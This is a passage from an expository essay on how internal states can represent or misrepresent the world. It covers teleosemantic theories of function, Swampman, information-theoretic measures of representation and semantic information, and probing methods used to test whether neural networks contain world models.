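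In 1986 Dretske restated his view, defining a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something. A state can fail to perform its function, which leaves room for error. He tested the idea with the example of marine bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so direct them down to mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This looks like a natural mistake, but it is one only if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly.

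Dretske therefore added the condition that a creature represents something distant only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because the state then couldn't be indicating any fixed list of nearby signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement over whether this works. The condition also seems to exclude representations that an animal is born with. By 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped it as a general requirement, although he kept a role for learning in any content that explains behaviour. In the philosopher Stich's summary of the later theory, an internal state comes to control a movement because it indicates something. Indicating that thing then becomes the state's function, and the state is a belief, or at least a primitive kind of belief. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that this attempt to combine correlation with function fails,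 but in a way that points towards a better theory.

### Two theories of biological function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander start by defining a part's function historically, as whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Pumping is therefore a heart's function, even if that heart has stopped.

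Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger at that place and time; otherwise it wasted energy. So the slap means "danger here, now". In general, a message means whatever had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers exist.

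Millikan's theory doesn't need a strong correlation. The alarm call described earlier raises the probability of an eagle from 1% to 20%. If animals that fled on hearing it left more offspring because they sometimes escaped an eagle, the call means that an eagle is near, even though it is false four times out of five. Under the rule that Sober and colleagues discuss, the call would also mean everything else that it makes more likely. Millikan's theory limits the meaning to the condition that explains why fleeing led to more offspring.

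Millikan asks what had to be present for snapping to feed the frog's ancestors. The answer is food, so the frog's state means "frog food" and not a pattern of light, which never fed a frog. One objection is that the food also had to be free of disease, with no crow nearby to eat the frog, so by the same reasoning the state would mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes could pick up signs of infection and crows, which they can't. This reply makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect, not only on what the consumer needs.

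On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Selection can only have favoured abilities that the frog's ancestors had, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. To rule out patterns of light, Neander adds that the visual system responded to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. A healthy frog that snaps at a speck of ash is therefore not mistaken about what it sees. But a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, and on Neander's theory its visual state misrepresents the hand.

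Paul Pietroski invented a case on which the two theories differ more sharply. Some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, acquire a mutation that lets them detect red. They enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's new state means that there are no snorf about, while Neander's implies that it means red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run towards them, which makes Millikan's answer hard to accept as an account of what the kimu see. Millikan accepts the consequence and points out that a tortoise can presumably think of something as food even though nutritional value is invisible.

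Both theories make error possible without an observer to define it, which correlation alone did not do. But they give different answers about whether the same frog, with the same ancestry, is wrong about the ash, so the history of selection doesn't settle the content of the frog's state without a further decision about whether the producer or the consumer matters. Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns are the ones needed in the science of vision, while Carolyn Price defends contents like Millikan's because they make better sense of behaviour. Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no exact content, much as "bald" has no exact boundary. That seems tolerable for a frog, provided that the same isn't true of human beliefs.

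Functions might also help explain how a state in an artificial network can be mistaken. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* suggests that researchers should ask what training optimised an activation pattern to do, as well as what the pattern responds to. A commenter objects that training acts on the performance of the whole network. A network could classify animals perfectly without any part having the function of detecting horses. Each part could respond to some odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as the network had enough parts in the right arrangement.

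### Swampman

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance in a swamp. The copy, called Swampman, talks like Davidson and greets Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But neither selection nor training shaped his brain, so on the standard historical theories his brain states have no functions or content, and he has no beliefs, true or false. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this consequence was the main thing keeping sympathetic colleagues from accepting such theories.

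On the correlation view, by contrast, he has a model almost immediately, though one of a kind that cannot be mistaken. His states share no information with his surroundings at the moment he forms, since the match is a coincidence, but they begin to do so as soon as light reaches his eyes.

Millikan and Neander, who defend functional theories, say that the intuition about Swampman is false. Water turned out to be H₂O, although in 1700 it was natural to think there could be water without H₂O, and they hold that belief similarly turned out to have a historical nature. This reply is consistent, but the comparison relies on their theory being as well established as chemistry. David Papineau, another defender, grants that Swampman might have beliefs but says the theory describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where nothing like Swampman exists. Critics respond that a theory hasn't fully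 explained what belief is if it allows that beliefs could exist without selection.

One can also change the account of function. Bence Nanay defines a part's function by what would contribute to the organism's fitness, so a part can have a function without having a past. Nicholas Shea counts a system's own survival so far among the things that can confer functions. Theories that allow learning to confer functions would also let Swampman acquire functions over time. These changes limit the problem to his first moments or remove it, but Nanay's definition has met heavy criticism.

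### Error as a gap between probabilities

One reader of the dialogue explains error without appealing to functions. On this view, responding to a cow at night with the "horse" state is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If the observer expects a torch to reveal brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state means "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

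This can be made exact. Suppose that we decode each memory state m as a set of probabilities qₘ(e) for the possible states of the environment. The gap between these and the true probabilities is

D(m) = Σ p(e|m) log₂ [ p(e|m) / qₘ(e) ].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018) uses the same measure, with the two sets in the opposite order, in its account of how a brain that predicts its own inputs can misrepresent the world.

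In the coin example, decode "heads" in memory as a 90% probability of heads, and "tails" as a 90% probability of tails. With the original wiring, the gap is zero. With the backwards wiring, it is 0.8 × log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits. So the measure does distinguish the truthful memory from the misleading one. It also has a simple relation to mutual information, because

average of log₂ [ qₘ(e) / p(e) ] = I(M;E) − average of D(m).

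The left-hand side measures how much better or worse the decoded probabilities are, on average, than those of someone who ignores the memory. It equals the mutual information when the reader decodes the memory perfectly. For the original wiring, it is 0.53 bits. For the backwards wiring, it is 0.53 − 2.54, or about −2 bits, so a reader who trusts the labels would do better to assume that both faces are equally likely.

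The repair changes what counts as an error. With the original wiring, the memory holds "heads" in some runs in which the coin shows tails. The gap is zero even in those runs, because 90% was the right probability of heads given that reading, whereas a belief that the coin shows heads would have been false. One can grade single runs by comparing the decoded probabilities with the facts, for instance by the surprise, −log₂ qₘ(e), which is 0.15 bits if the coin shows heads and 3.32 bits if it shows tails. The 2018 paper also discusses a measure that compares representations with the facts. An agent that wrongly takes its sensor to be 99% reliable may reason faultlessly from that assumption, but the probabilities it reaches are 0.21 bits from the true ones.

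All of this depends on the decoder. If we swap the labels when we decode the backwards memory, its gap falls to zero and it was never in error. The formula measures how far q is from the truth, but to apply it we must already assume that q is about the coin and that a particular memory state expresses it. A defender of the repair could say that the right decoder is the one built into the agent, for example in the odds at which it bets when its memory holds "heads". This is reasonable, but like the appeal to usable information, it makes the definition depend on a user.

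### What a belief does

A state can have definite content and be wrong without being a belief. A car's fuel gauge, whose function is to indicate how much petrol is left, can be wrong, but it doesn't believe anything.

A belief doesn't have to correlate with its subject. Dretske describes a person so gullible that they will believe almost anything, including that there are three elephants in somebody's garden, so their belief is no guide to whether the elephants are there. On Dretske's account, this person still knows the elephants are there when they see them, because this time the information caused the belief. He uses information to help distinguish knowledge from mere belief, which may carry no information about its subject.

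Beliefs are usually thought to lead to other beliefs. Floridi imagines an oracle with a magic coin that lands heads whenever the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes and tails whenever it is no, so the coin correlates perfectly with the truth. A scribe writes down the answers: Berlin is in Germany, Berlin is not the capital of France, Germany is in Europe. Floridi holds that the scribe has information but not knowledge, because no answer is evidence for, or explains, any other. Each depends only on its own toss. He doesn't blame luck, since the coin never fails. Floridi is writing about knowledge, but isolated answers also lack something we expect of beliefs. Someone who believes that Berlin is in Germany and that Germany is in Europe should be ready to conclude that Berlin is in Europe without tossing the coin again.

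Beliefs also guide action, but only together with desires. A belief that there is food in the fridge leads a hungry person to the kitchen, but not someone who has just eaten. Papineau, following Frank Ramsey, uses this to explain content. In his theory, a desire's content is the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. The belief that sends a hungry person to the fridge is that there is food in it, because that is what would make the trip succeed.

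The theory needs some changes too. The trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether the person can walk there, so Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then compares the sets to work out what each belief contributes. Even if every belief in the set is true, the action may fail because there is no oxygen or gravity, and the person may have no beliefs about either.

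The controller with the backwards memory reliably leaves the coin showing tails. We can say that it wants heads and is usually wrong about the coin, or that it wants tails and is usually right, and its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Papineau settles desires first, so if a designer or a history of rewards shaped the controller to produce heads, his approach favours the first description. Other uses of the same memory would also help us choose between them. Suppose the controller also uses it to place bets, and loses money nine times out of ten. A false belief about the coin explains both failures, whereas anyone who insists that the memory is right must suppose that the controller wants tails and also wants to lose its money.

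## Which stronger statistical conditions have been proposed?

Functions, decoders and desires can each help explain how an internal state could be mistaken, but each adds something beyond the probabilities. Other researchers use only statistics and physics but require more than positive mutual information. Their conditions concern what the agent's current senses leave out, what it needs in order to predict, and what it needs in order to survive.

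### Subtracting what the senses supply

Marstaller and colleagues don't count a digital camera's copy of a scene as a representation, because taking a picture teaches the camera nothing that will affect what it does later. To rule out such copies, they define representation, R, as the information that M shares with E once S is known:

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S).

This is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the world that the memory removes for someone who already sees the current sensor reading.

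In the coin example, S is the third reading, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin. If M holds the last reading, it equals S, so R is 0. If M holds the vote, it agrees with S with probability 0.91, which leaves 0.146 bits. It disagrees with probability 0.09, when the first two readings both contradict the third, which leaves 0.469 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.175 bits, so R = 0.469 − 0.175 = 0.29. The count and the full recording each leave 0.138 bits, so R is 0.33 for both.

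R therefore excludes an agent that only copies its current input, but the recorder ties for the highest score. A video camera also passes if its earlier frames show anything about the scene that the current frame doesn't. A single photograph passes once the lens cap is back on, because the sensor then shows only darkness while the stored picture still shares information with the room. Encrypting the recording with a fixed scheme does not change R.

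The score also depends on which parts of the agent we count as sensor and which as memory. Suppose an engineer gives the sensor a buffer that holds all three readings. If we count the buffer as part of S, R falls to 0 for all four memories, although the agent works as before.

Taking S into account can also raise the score. In the earlier case of an agent that compares a coin with a random bit, suppose the sensor reports only whether the two match, and M stores the random bit. R is then one bit, although I(M;E) is zero. This may be reasonable, because the agent needs the memory to interpret the reading. But it means R isn't simply a stricter version of the correlation view.

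### Catching blocks with a blind spot

Marstaller and colleagues tested whether R rises when agents benefit from remembering. Each simulated agent moved left or right along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose sides joined up. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and the agent had to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. Its four upward-looking sensors had a two-square blind spot in the middle, so the agent could tell the block's size from only three of the eight possible input patterns. To succeed, the agent had to compare readings from different moments and predict where the block would land.

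The researchers evolved two types of controller, neural networks and "Markov brains", each with four input nodes, ten internal nodes and two output nodes. The neural networks added up weighted inputs and passed the sum through a smooth curve. In the Markov brains, every node was either on or off, and logic gates set its next value. An evolutionary algorithm scored 100 controllers on all 80 possible starting conditions, copied the better ones with mutations, and repeated this for 10,000 generations. The score depended only on catching and avoiding blocks, not on R. The researchers ran this process 200 times for each type.

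To calculate R, they reduced the world's 1,600 possible states to four two-way distinctions: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

Average R rose with performance in both types, but it rose further in the Markov brains. The Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher R tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the final neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is small enough to be chance.

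Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories form less easily in the neural networks. The way they measured R may also have lowered its value. The networks' internal nodes could take any value between −1 and 1, but they recorded only whether each value was above or below zero. They argue that such rounding introduces no bias, but their argument applies to very fine rounding, and theirs was as coarse as possible. By the data processing inequality, discarding the exact values can lower R but cannot raise it, so the networks may have represented more than was measured.

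R doesn't measure whether an agent uses what it remembers. In the Markov brains, though, the information that current sensor readings gave about the next movement rose at first and then fell over the generations, which suggests that internal states were increasingly guiding the agents. In both types of agent, R was higher for the world two steps earlier than for the present world, which makes sense because it takes at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving.

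The researchers also claim that representations in their sense can misrepresent, whereas information in the sensors "always truthfully correlates with the environment". A memory can be out of date when a current reading is not, but current readings can also be wrong, as the coin agent's is one time in ten. R stays the same if we swap the labels in the memory, so it allows for error without determining which states are errors. It also leaves out goals, although the researchers exclude the camera partly because nothing specifies what its internal states are for.

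### Keeping only what matters for the future

The recorder ties with the count because R has no penalty for unnecessary detail. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of patterns in random processes, does. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories x and x′ in the same group if they support the same predictions:

x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

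Each group is a causal state, and knowing it allows predictions as good as those from the whole history. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no smaller summary achieves this, and that the smallest summary is unique apart from its labels.

Suppose the coin agent's future consists of more readings of the same coin. Two sequences of three readings support the same predictions only if they contain the same number of heads, so the count is the causal state. Of the four memories, only the count meets the condition. The last reading and the vote can be the same for sequences that support different predictions, and the recording can differ between sequences that support the same predictions.

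Even the smallest sufficient memory holds more information than it shares with the future. The count of heads has an entropy of 1.84 bits but shares only 0.86 bits with all future readings combined. The count has to distinguish three heads from two because they justify different degrees of confidence, even though later readings will reveal little about which of the two occurred.

An advantage of this definition is that it refers only to the agent's past and future inputs, so an investigator can apply it without choosing E or deciding whether the memory is about the coin. But it leaves the distality problem unsolved, because it gives no reason to say that a causal state is about the coin and not just about the readings.

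Whether the condition excludes the recorder depends on the world. Suppose a fault makes the sensor repeat its first three readings in order forever. The order then matters for prediction, so the full recording is the causal state and the count fails the condition. If somebody instead tosses the coin again before each reading, every history supports the same predictions, so there is only one causal state and an agent with no memory passes.

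The condition is also all or nothing. The vote and the last reading both fail it, although the vote misses almost none of the available information about a fourth reading. Almost any real agent would fail it in a complicated world, so a graded measure such as Fiderer and colleagues' predictive gap is more useful. The condition also doesn't require the agent to use the state. The count would still be the causal state if we cut the wire between the memory and the controller's hand.

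### Predicting the results of actions

An agent also needs to predict what would happen if it acted in different ways. In 2001, the computer scientists Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations for this purpose. In this approach, a test is a sequence of future actions paired with a sequence of observations. The agent's state consists of the probabilities, for a set of tests, that the observations would occur if the agent took the actions. This definition doesn't refer to a hidden E.

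Suppose the coin agent can either leave the coin or toss it before each new reading, and let p be the probability, given the history, that the coin currently shows heads. The test "leave the coin, and the next reading is heads" has probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.899 after three heads, 0.82 after two, 0.18 after one and 0.101 after none. The test "toss the coin, and the next reading is heads" always has probability 0.5. The first test's probability determines p, and p determines the probabilities of all other tests, so the first test's probability can serve as the whole state.

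Baltieri and colleagues note that these representations match the environment's causal states if we include every possible test. They then define causal states for the agent alone and for the agent and environment together. In their coin example, described earlier, the controller tosses the coin and then leaves it for one turn. If the reading on that turn is heads, the controller leaves the coin for one more turn before tossing again. Otherwise, it tosses immediately.

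| What the model is of | What it predicts | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Readings, given any sequence of actions | Infinitely many |
| The agent | Actions, given any sequence of readings | 3 |
| The two together | The actions and readings that will actually occur | 5 |

The agent has three states because the controller can be about to toss the coin, leave it for the first time or leave it for the second time. If the readings are again right 90% of the time, there are five joint states. There is one when the controller is about to toss, because the coin's present face doesn't matter. There are two when it is about to leave the coin for the first time, because p is either 0.9 or 0.1. There are two more when it is about to leave the coin for the second time, because p is 0.988 if both readings since the toss were heads, and 0.5 if they were tails and then heads. The environment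 has infinitely many states because an agent that kept leaving the coin could keep reaching new values of p.

The joint model doesn't specify what would happen if the controller left the coin for three turns in a row, because this never occurs. Baltieri and colleagues also construct a restricted environment model, which makes ordinary predictions for actions that the controller might take and returns a failure signal for any others. In the example, it has six states: the five joint states and one for failure. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model completely, but this isn't generally true of the full environment model.

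Recordings of the agent's behaviour alone can't close this gap. Someone with unlimited recordings of the controller could work out the joint model, but to predict the effect of leaving the coin for longer, they would have to assume that the coin behaves on the third turn as it did on the second. An agent that plans needs to make such predictions, since planning involves comparing actions that it mostly won't take. Baltieri and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs in neural networks are ambiguous in the same way, since a belief-like state could belong to a model of the environment, of the network or of both.

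### Information that a system needs to survive

None of the conditions so far requires that losing the information would affect the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) add this requirement in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They call any statistical dependence between a system and its surroundings "syntactic information", and the part that the system needs to continue existing "semantic information". To identify that part, they consider how well the system would survive if the dependence were broken.

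If we swapped rocks between fields, they would be no more likely to crumble within a year. If we moved hurricanes to other places with warm ocean and cool air, they would be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to random surroundings, more of them would die within the year. The birds' memories therefore contain semantic information, while the traces in a rock contain little or none.

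To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose a viability function, V, which measures how well the system is continuing to exist after a chosen time. Let M now be the condition of the whole system at the start, including its memory. A full scrambling replaces the joint probabilities p(m,e) with p(m)p(e), so that M and E are independent but each has the same probabilities as before. The value of the information is

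ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

They also consider partial scramblings. Each one divides the possible environment states into groups and removes the system's information about which state within a group is the actual one. The amount of semantic information is the smallest I(M;E) that any such scrambling can leave without changing V.

In their example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which one. The agent therefore starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one without moving, so confusing places 2, 3 and 4 does no harm. But it has to distinguish these from place 1 and place 5, because it can reach food there only by moving in the right direction. The three groups (place 1, places 2 to 4, and place 5) have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits.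 This is the agent's semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

The definition excludes a recording that the agent never uses. Suppose food is in one of two boxes with equal probability, and the agent takes three independent readings of its location, each right 90% of the time. The agent can open only one box and starves if that box is empty. If we measure viability by the probability of survival, an agent that follows the majority of its recorded readings survives with probability 0.972. Scrambling the recording reduces this to 0.5, so the recording contains semantic information. But if the agent keeps the recording and opens a box at random, it survives with probability 0.5 whether or not the recording is scrambled, so the recording contains no semantic information.

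| What M holds | I(M;E) | R | Smallest sufficient summary? | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 0.53 | 0 | No | 0.53 |
| Majority vote | 0.82 | 0.29 | No | 0.82 |
| Count | 0.86 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.86 |
| Full recording, used | 0.86 | 0.33 | No | 0.86 |
| Full recording, unused | 0.86 | 0.33 | No | 0 |

### What to scramble, and for how long

The score of 0.86 bits for the recording the agent uses is too high, because the agent uses only the majority of the readings, which shares 0.82 bits with the food's location. The other 0.04 bits come from whether the readings were unanimous, which doesn't affect what the agent does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method can't remove only these 0.04 bits, because it works by merging environment states. There are only two boxes, so it can either merge them, which destroys all the information, or keep them distinct, which destroys none.

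A different intervention would replace each recording with a randomly chosen one that has the same majority. The agent would still survive with probability 0.972, but only 0.82 bits would remain. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that their way of scrambling is the best. In this case, the choice of scrambling determines whether the method detects the unnecessary detail in the recording.

The amount of semantic information also depends on the time span over which survival is measured. An hour after opening the empty box, the agent is hungry but alive, so scrambling has no effect on survival and the memory contains no semantic information. After enough time for it to starve, the memory contains 0.86 bits. After a century, the agent is dead either way, so the amount is zero again. The value can also change sign. If the food keeps the agent alive for a week but slowly poisons it, finding the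 food may help it survive the week and prevent it from surviving the year.

For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest time spans from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. They also suggest that an investigator could choose the time span, system boundary and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but the result would still describe the system only for that time span and those starting probabilities.

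It may also be unclear which bits are meaningful. Suppose an agent knows the locations of two equally good meals but has time to reach only one. It is harmed only if it loses both pieces of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that such cases can have several optimal scramblings, each of which assigns different content to the agent's states.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

The method also applies to information that a system acquires over time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this by transfer entropy, I(Eₜ;Mₜ₊₁|Mₜ), the information that the system's next state shares with the environment beyond what its present state provides. Since the definition doesn't refer to ancestry, Swampman could have semantic information as soon as he used his eyes to avoid danger.

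Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, used this version to study a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel and dies when the fuel runs out. When it senses food, it turns towards the food and keeps going until something to eat is within reach. The researchers made the sensor less accurate by adding a random error to the direction, distributed uniformly up to a fraction η of a half-turn on either side. Each sighting therefore provides log₂(1/η) bits of information about the direction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability by average lifetime.

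Noise had little effect on lifetime until it was large enough to make the forager miss its food. If the forager has reach r and can sense food up to a distance d, this happens when a sighting provides fewer than

log₂ [ π / arcsin(r/d) ] bits.

For example, suppose the forager can sense food at twice its reach. Even at that distance, it will pass within reach of the food if its direction is wrong by no more than 30 degrees, a sixth of 180 degrees, so it needs log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If it can sense food at ten times its reach, it needs 4.97 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel.

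Kolchinsky and Wolpert's strict definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, so it doesn't give this threshold. Even above the threshold, extra bits can help the forager live slightly longer, because a more accurate forager takes slightly shorter paths. An exact direction contains infinitely many bits, so a perfect sensor could have infinite semantic information. Sowinski and colleagues instead look for the region where each extra bit adds most to the forager's lifetime.

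Their model also shows how much the result depends on the supply of food. A forager whose sensor gives completely random directions still runs into food by accident. Let v be its speed and v* the speed at which these accidental finds would replace fuel as fast as it burns it. Its average lifetime is then

(time that its starting fuel would last) / (1 − v/v*).

At half of v*, this forager lives twice as long as it would without finding any food, and at nine tenths of v*, ten times as long. As v approaches v*, even this forager becomes effectively immortal, so scrambling a good sensor would do a forager no harm. The sensor's information would then no longer be semantic, although the sensor would work as before. It seems odd to say that an agent loses its model of where the food is because food has become plentiful.

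### Survival, error and models

Sowinski and colleagues say that viability comes from within the system, unlike a goal that an investigator assigns to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, more cautiously, say that the investigator chooses the viability function. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because an organism stays alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms. They defend this choice by arguing that it applies to any physical system, that an agent must usually continue to exist to achieve any other goal, and that it may be possible to derive a viability function from the system's dynamics. But they point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing.

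This partly defines purpose in physical terms, a possible answer to the worry that purposes depend on an observer. However, survival is only one purpose. A chess player's memory of the position on the board may affect every move without affecting how long the player lives. Also, if everyone on the sinking ship would have drowned even with the accurate map scrambled, the map has no semantic information over any period that ends after their deaths.

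Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their theory allows misrepresentation, which occurs when information has negative value. Suppose the agent in the two-box example always opens the box that most of its readings indicate is empty. It survives with probability 0.028, compared with 0.5 after scrambling, so the value of its information is −0.472. But the agent could be misusing correct information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own example is a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it, which they describe as taking the wrong actions given the information it has.

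Their definition of content makes it harder to call this misrepresentation. They define the semantic content of a system's state as the probabilities of the environment's states given that state, after the optimal scrambling. For an agent that stores the majority vote, "left" in memory means that the food is in the left box with probability 0.972. This probability is correct even in runs where the food is on the right, and it is the same whether the agent goes to the left box or avoids it. The negative value shows that using the information harms the agent on average, but it doesn't show that any particular state is false.

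The definition also includes states that few people would call models. Suppose an animal's coat is white when there is snow and brown when there isn't, which hides it from predators. If we swapped coats at random between animals in snowy and snowless places, predators would catch more of them. The colour of the coat therefore carries semantic information about the snow, even if the animal doesn't use it to infer anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't regard this as a failure, because they define semantic information without reference to any internal models or representations a system may have.

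## How do researchers decide whether a neural network has a world model?

Researchers can inspect a neural network far more thoroughly than they can an animal. They can record every number in its internal state, rerun it on any input and overwrite part of its activity mid-calculation. They still disagree about whether networks have world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split almost evenly over whether a system trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

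Mitchell also gives an example of why good performance doesn't establish that a network has a world model. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Its internal state correlated with malignancy partly because it correlated with the presence of rulers.

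### Probes

The usual way to look for a world model is to train a probe. To find out whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech, for example, researchers run it on thousands of sentences, record its activity at each word, and label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They train a simple function, the probe, to predict the label from the activity, and test it on new sentences. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they only compute weighted sums of the recorded numbers, while more powerful ones are small neural networks.

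Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe is a way of estimating mutual information. Let T be the property, R the network's activity, and H_q(T|R) the probe's average surprise at the correct label. No probe can do better than the true conditional entropy, so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

A better probe gives a tighter estimate, so on this view researchers should always use the most powerful probe they can train.

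If every sentence produces different activity in a network, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activity. The activity then contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. It can't contain more, by the data processing inequality, and it can't contain less, because the sentence can be recovered from it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us something about language but nothing about the network.

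Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with a baseline called fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. In English, the average uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. The best probe left 0.23 bits of this using BERT and 0.39 using the baseline. In Finnish, it left 0.25 bits using BERT and only 0.19 using the baseline. The mutual information can't actually be lower for BERT, because BERT's activity determines which word it was, and therefore the baseline's numbers too. The information was just harder for the probe to extract from BERT. BERT beat the baseline in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study ease of extraction instead, which is what usable information is meant to measure.

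### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also work out the answer for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They tested probes on ELMo, another language model:

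| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real tags, but the large neural network does nearly as well on the meaningless tags. Its success on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech.

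Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. They also argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from the network's activity encoding the answer. This is correct if the aim is to measure mutual information. But finding out what the network has computed requires separating its computation from the probe's, and mutual information can't do that.

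Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design them around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

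### The 2025 criteria

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is easy to read from a network's activity. In 2025, Li and colleagues set out what else researchers should check before saying that a network has learned a world model and uses it.

In their diagram, a world W produces data X through some process of observation, α. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into an output, Y. A world model, M, is a simplified picture of the world that one can reach by two routes. One route, φ, goes directly from the world to the picture. The other goes through the data and the network's activity, and then applies a probe, g. The network contains the model if both routes give the same result for every state w of the world:

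φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

In their example, the network controls a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room, X is what the camera records, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a probe can read the position from the network's activity. In practice, the match only has to be approximate.

Without further limits, every network would meet this definition, because one could choose any function as g and define the "picture of the world" as its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. The probe might have to be linear, for example, or read only a single artificial neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues suggest functions that people can understand and human labellers can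 apply, although they admit this is vague.

They then add three conditions.

A model is **learned** if no equally simple function can read it directly from the data. Otherwise, finding it in the network doesn't show what the network has done. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of gender, countries and their capitals, and other facts about the world. Researchers have found linear representations of geography in language models' activity, but Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that these are learned. Their other example is a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which shows that if two numbers fully describe a system's state, five successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct that state. A network that receives such readings may therefore seem to have discovered hidden dynamics that were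 already in its input.

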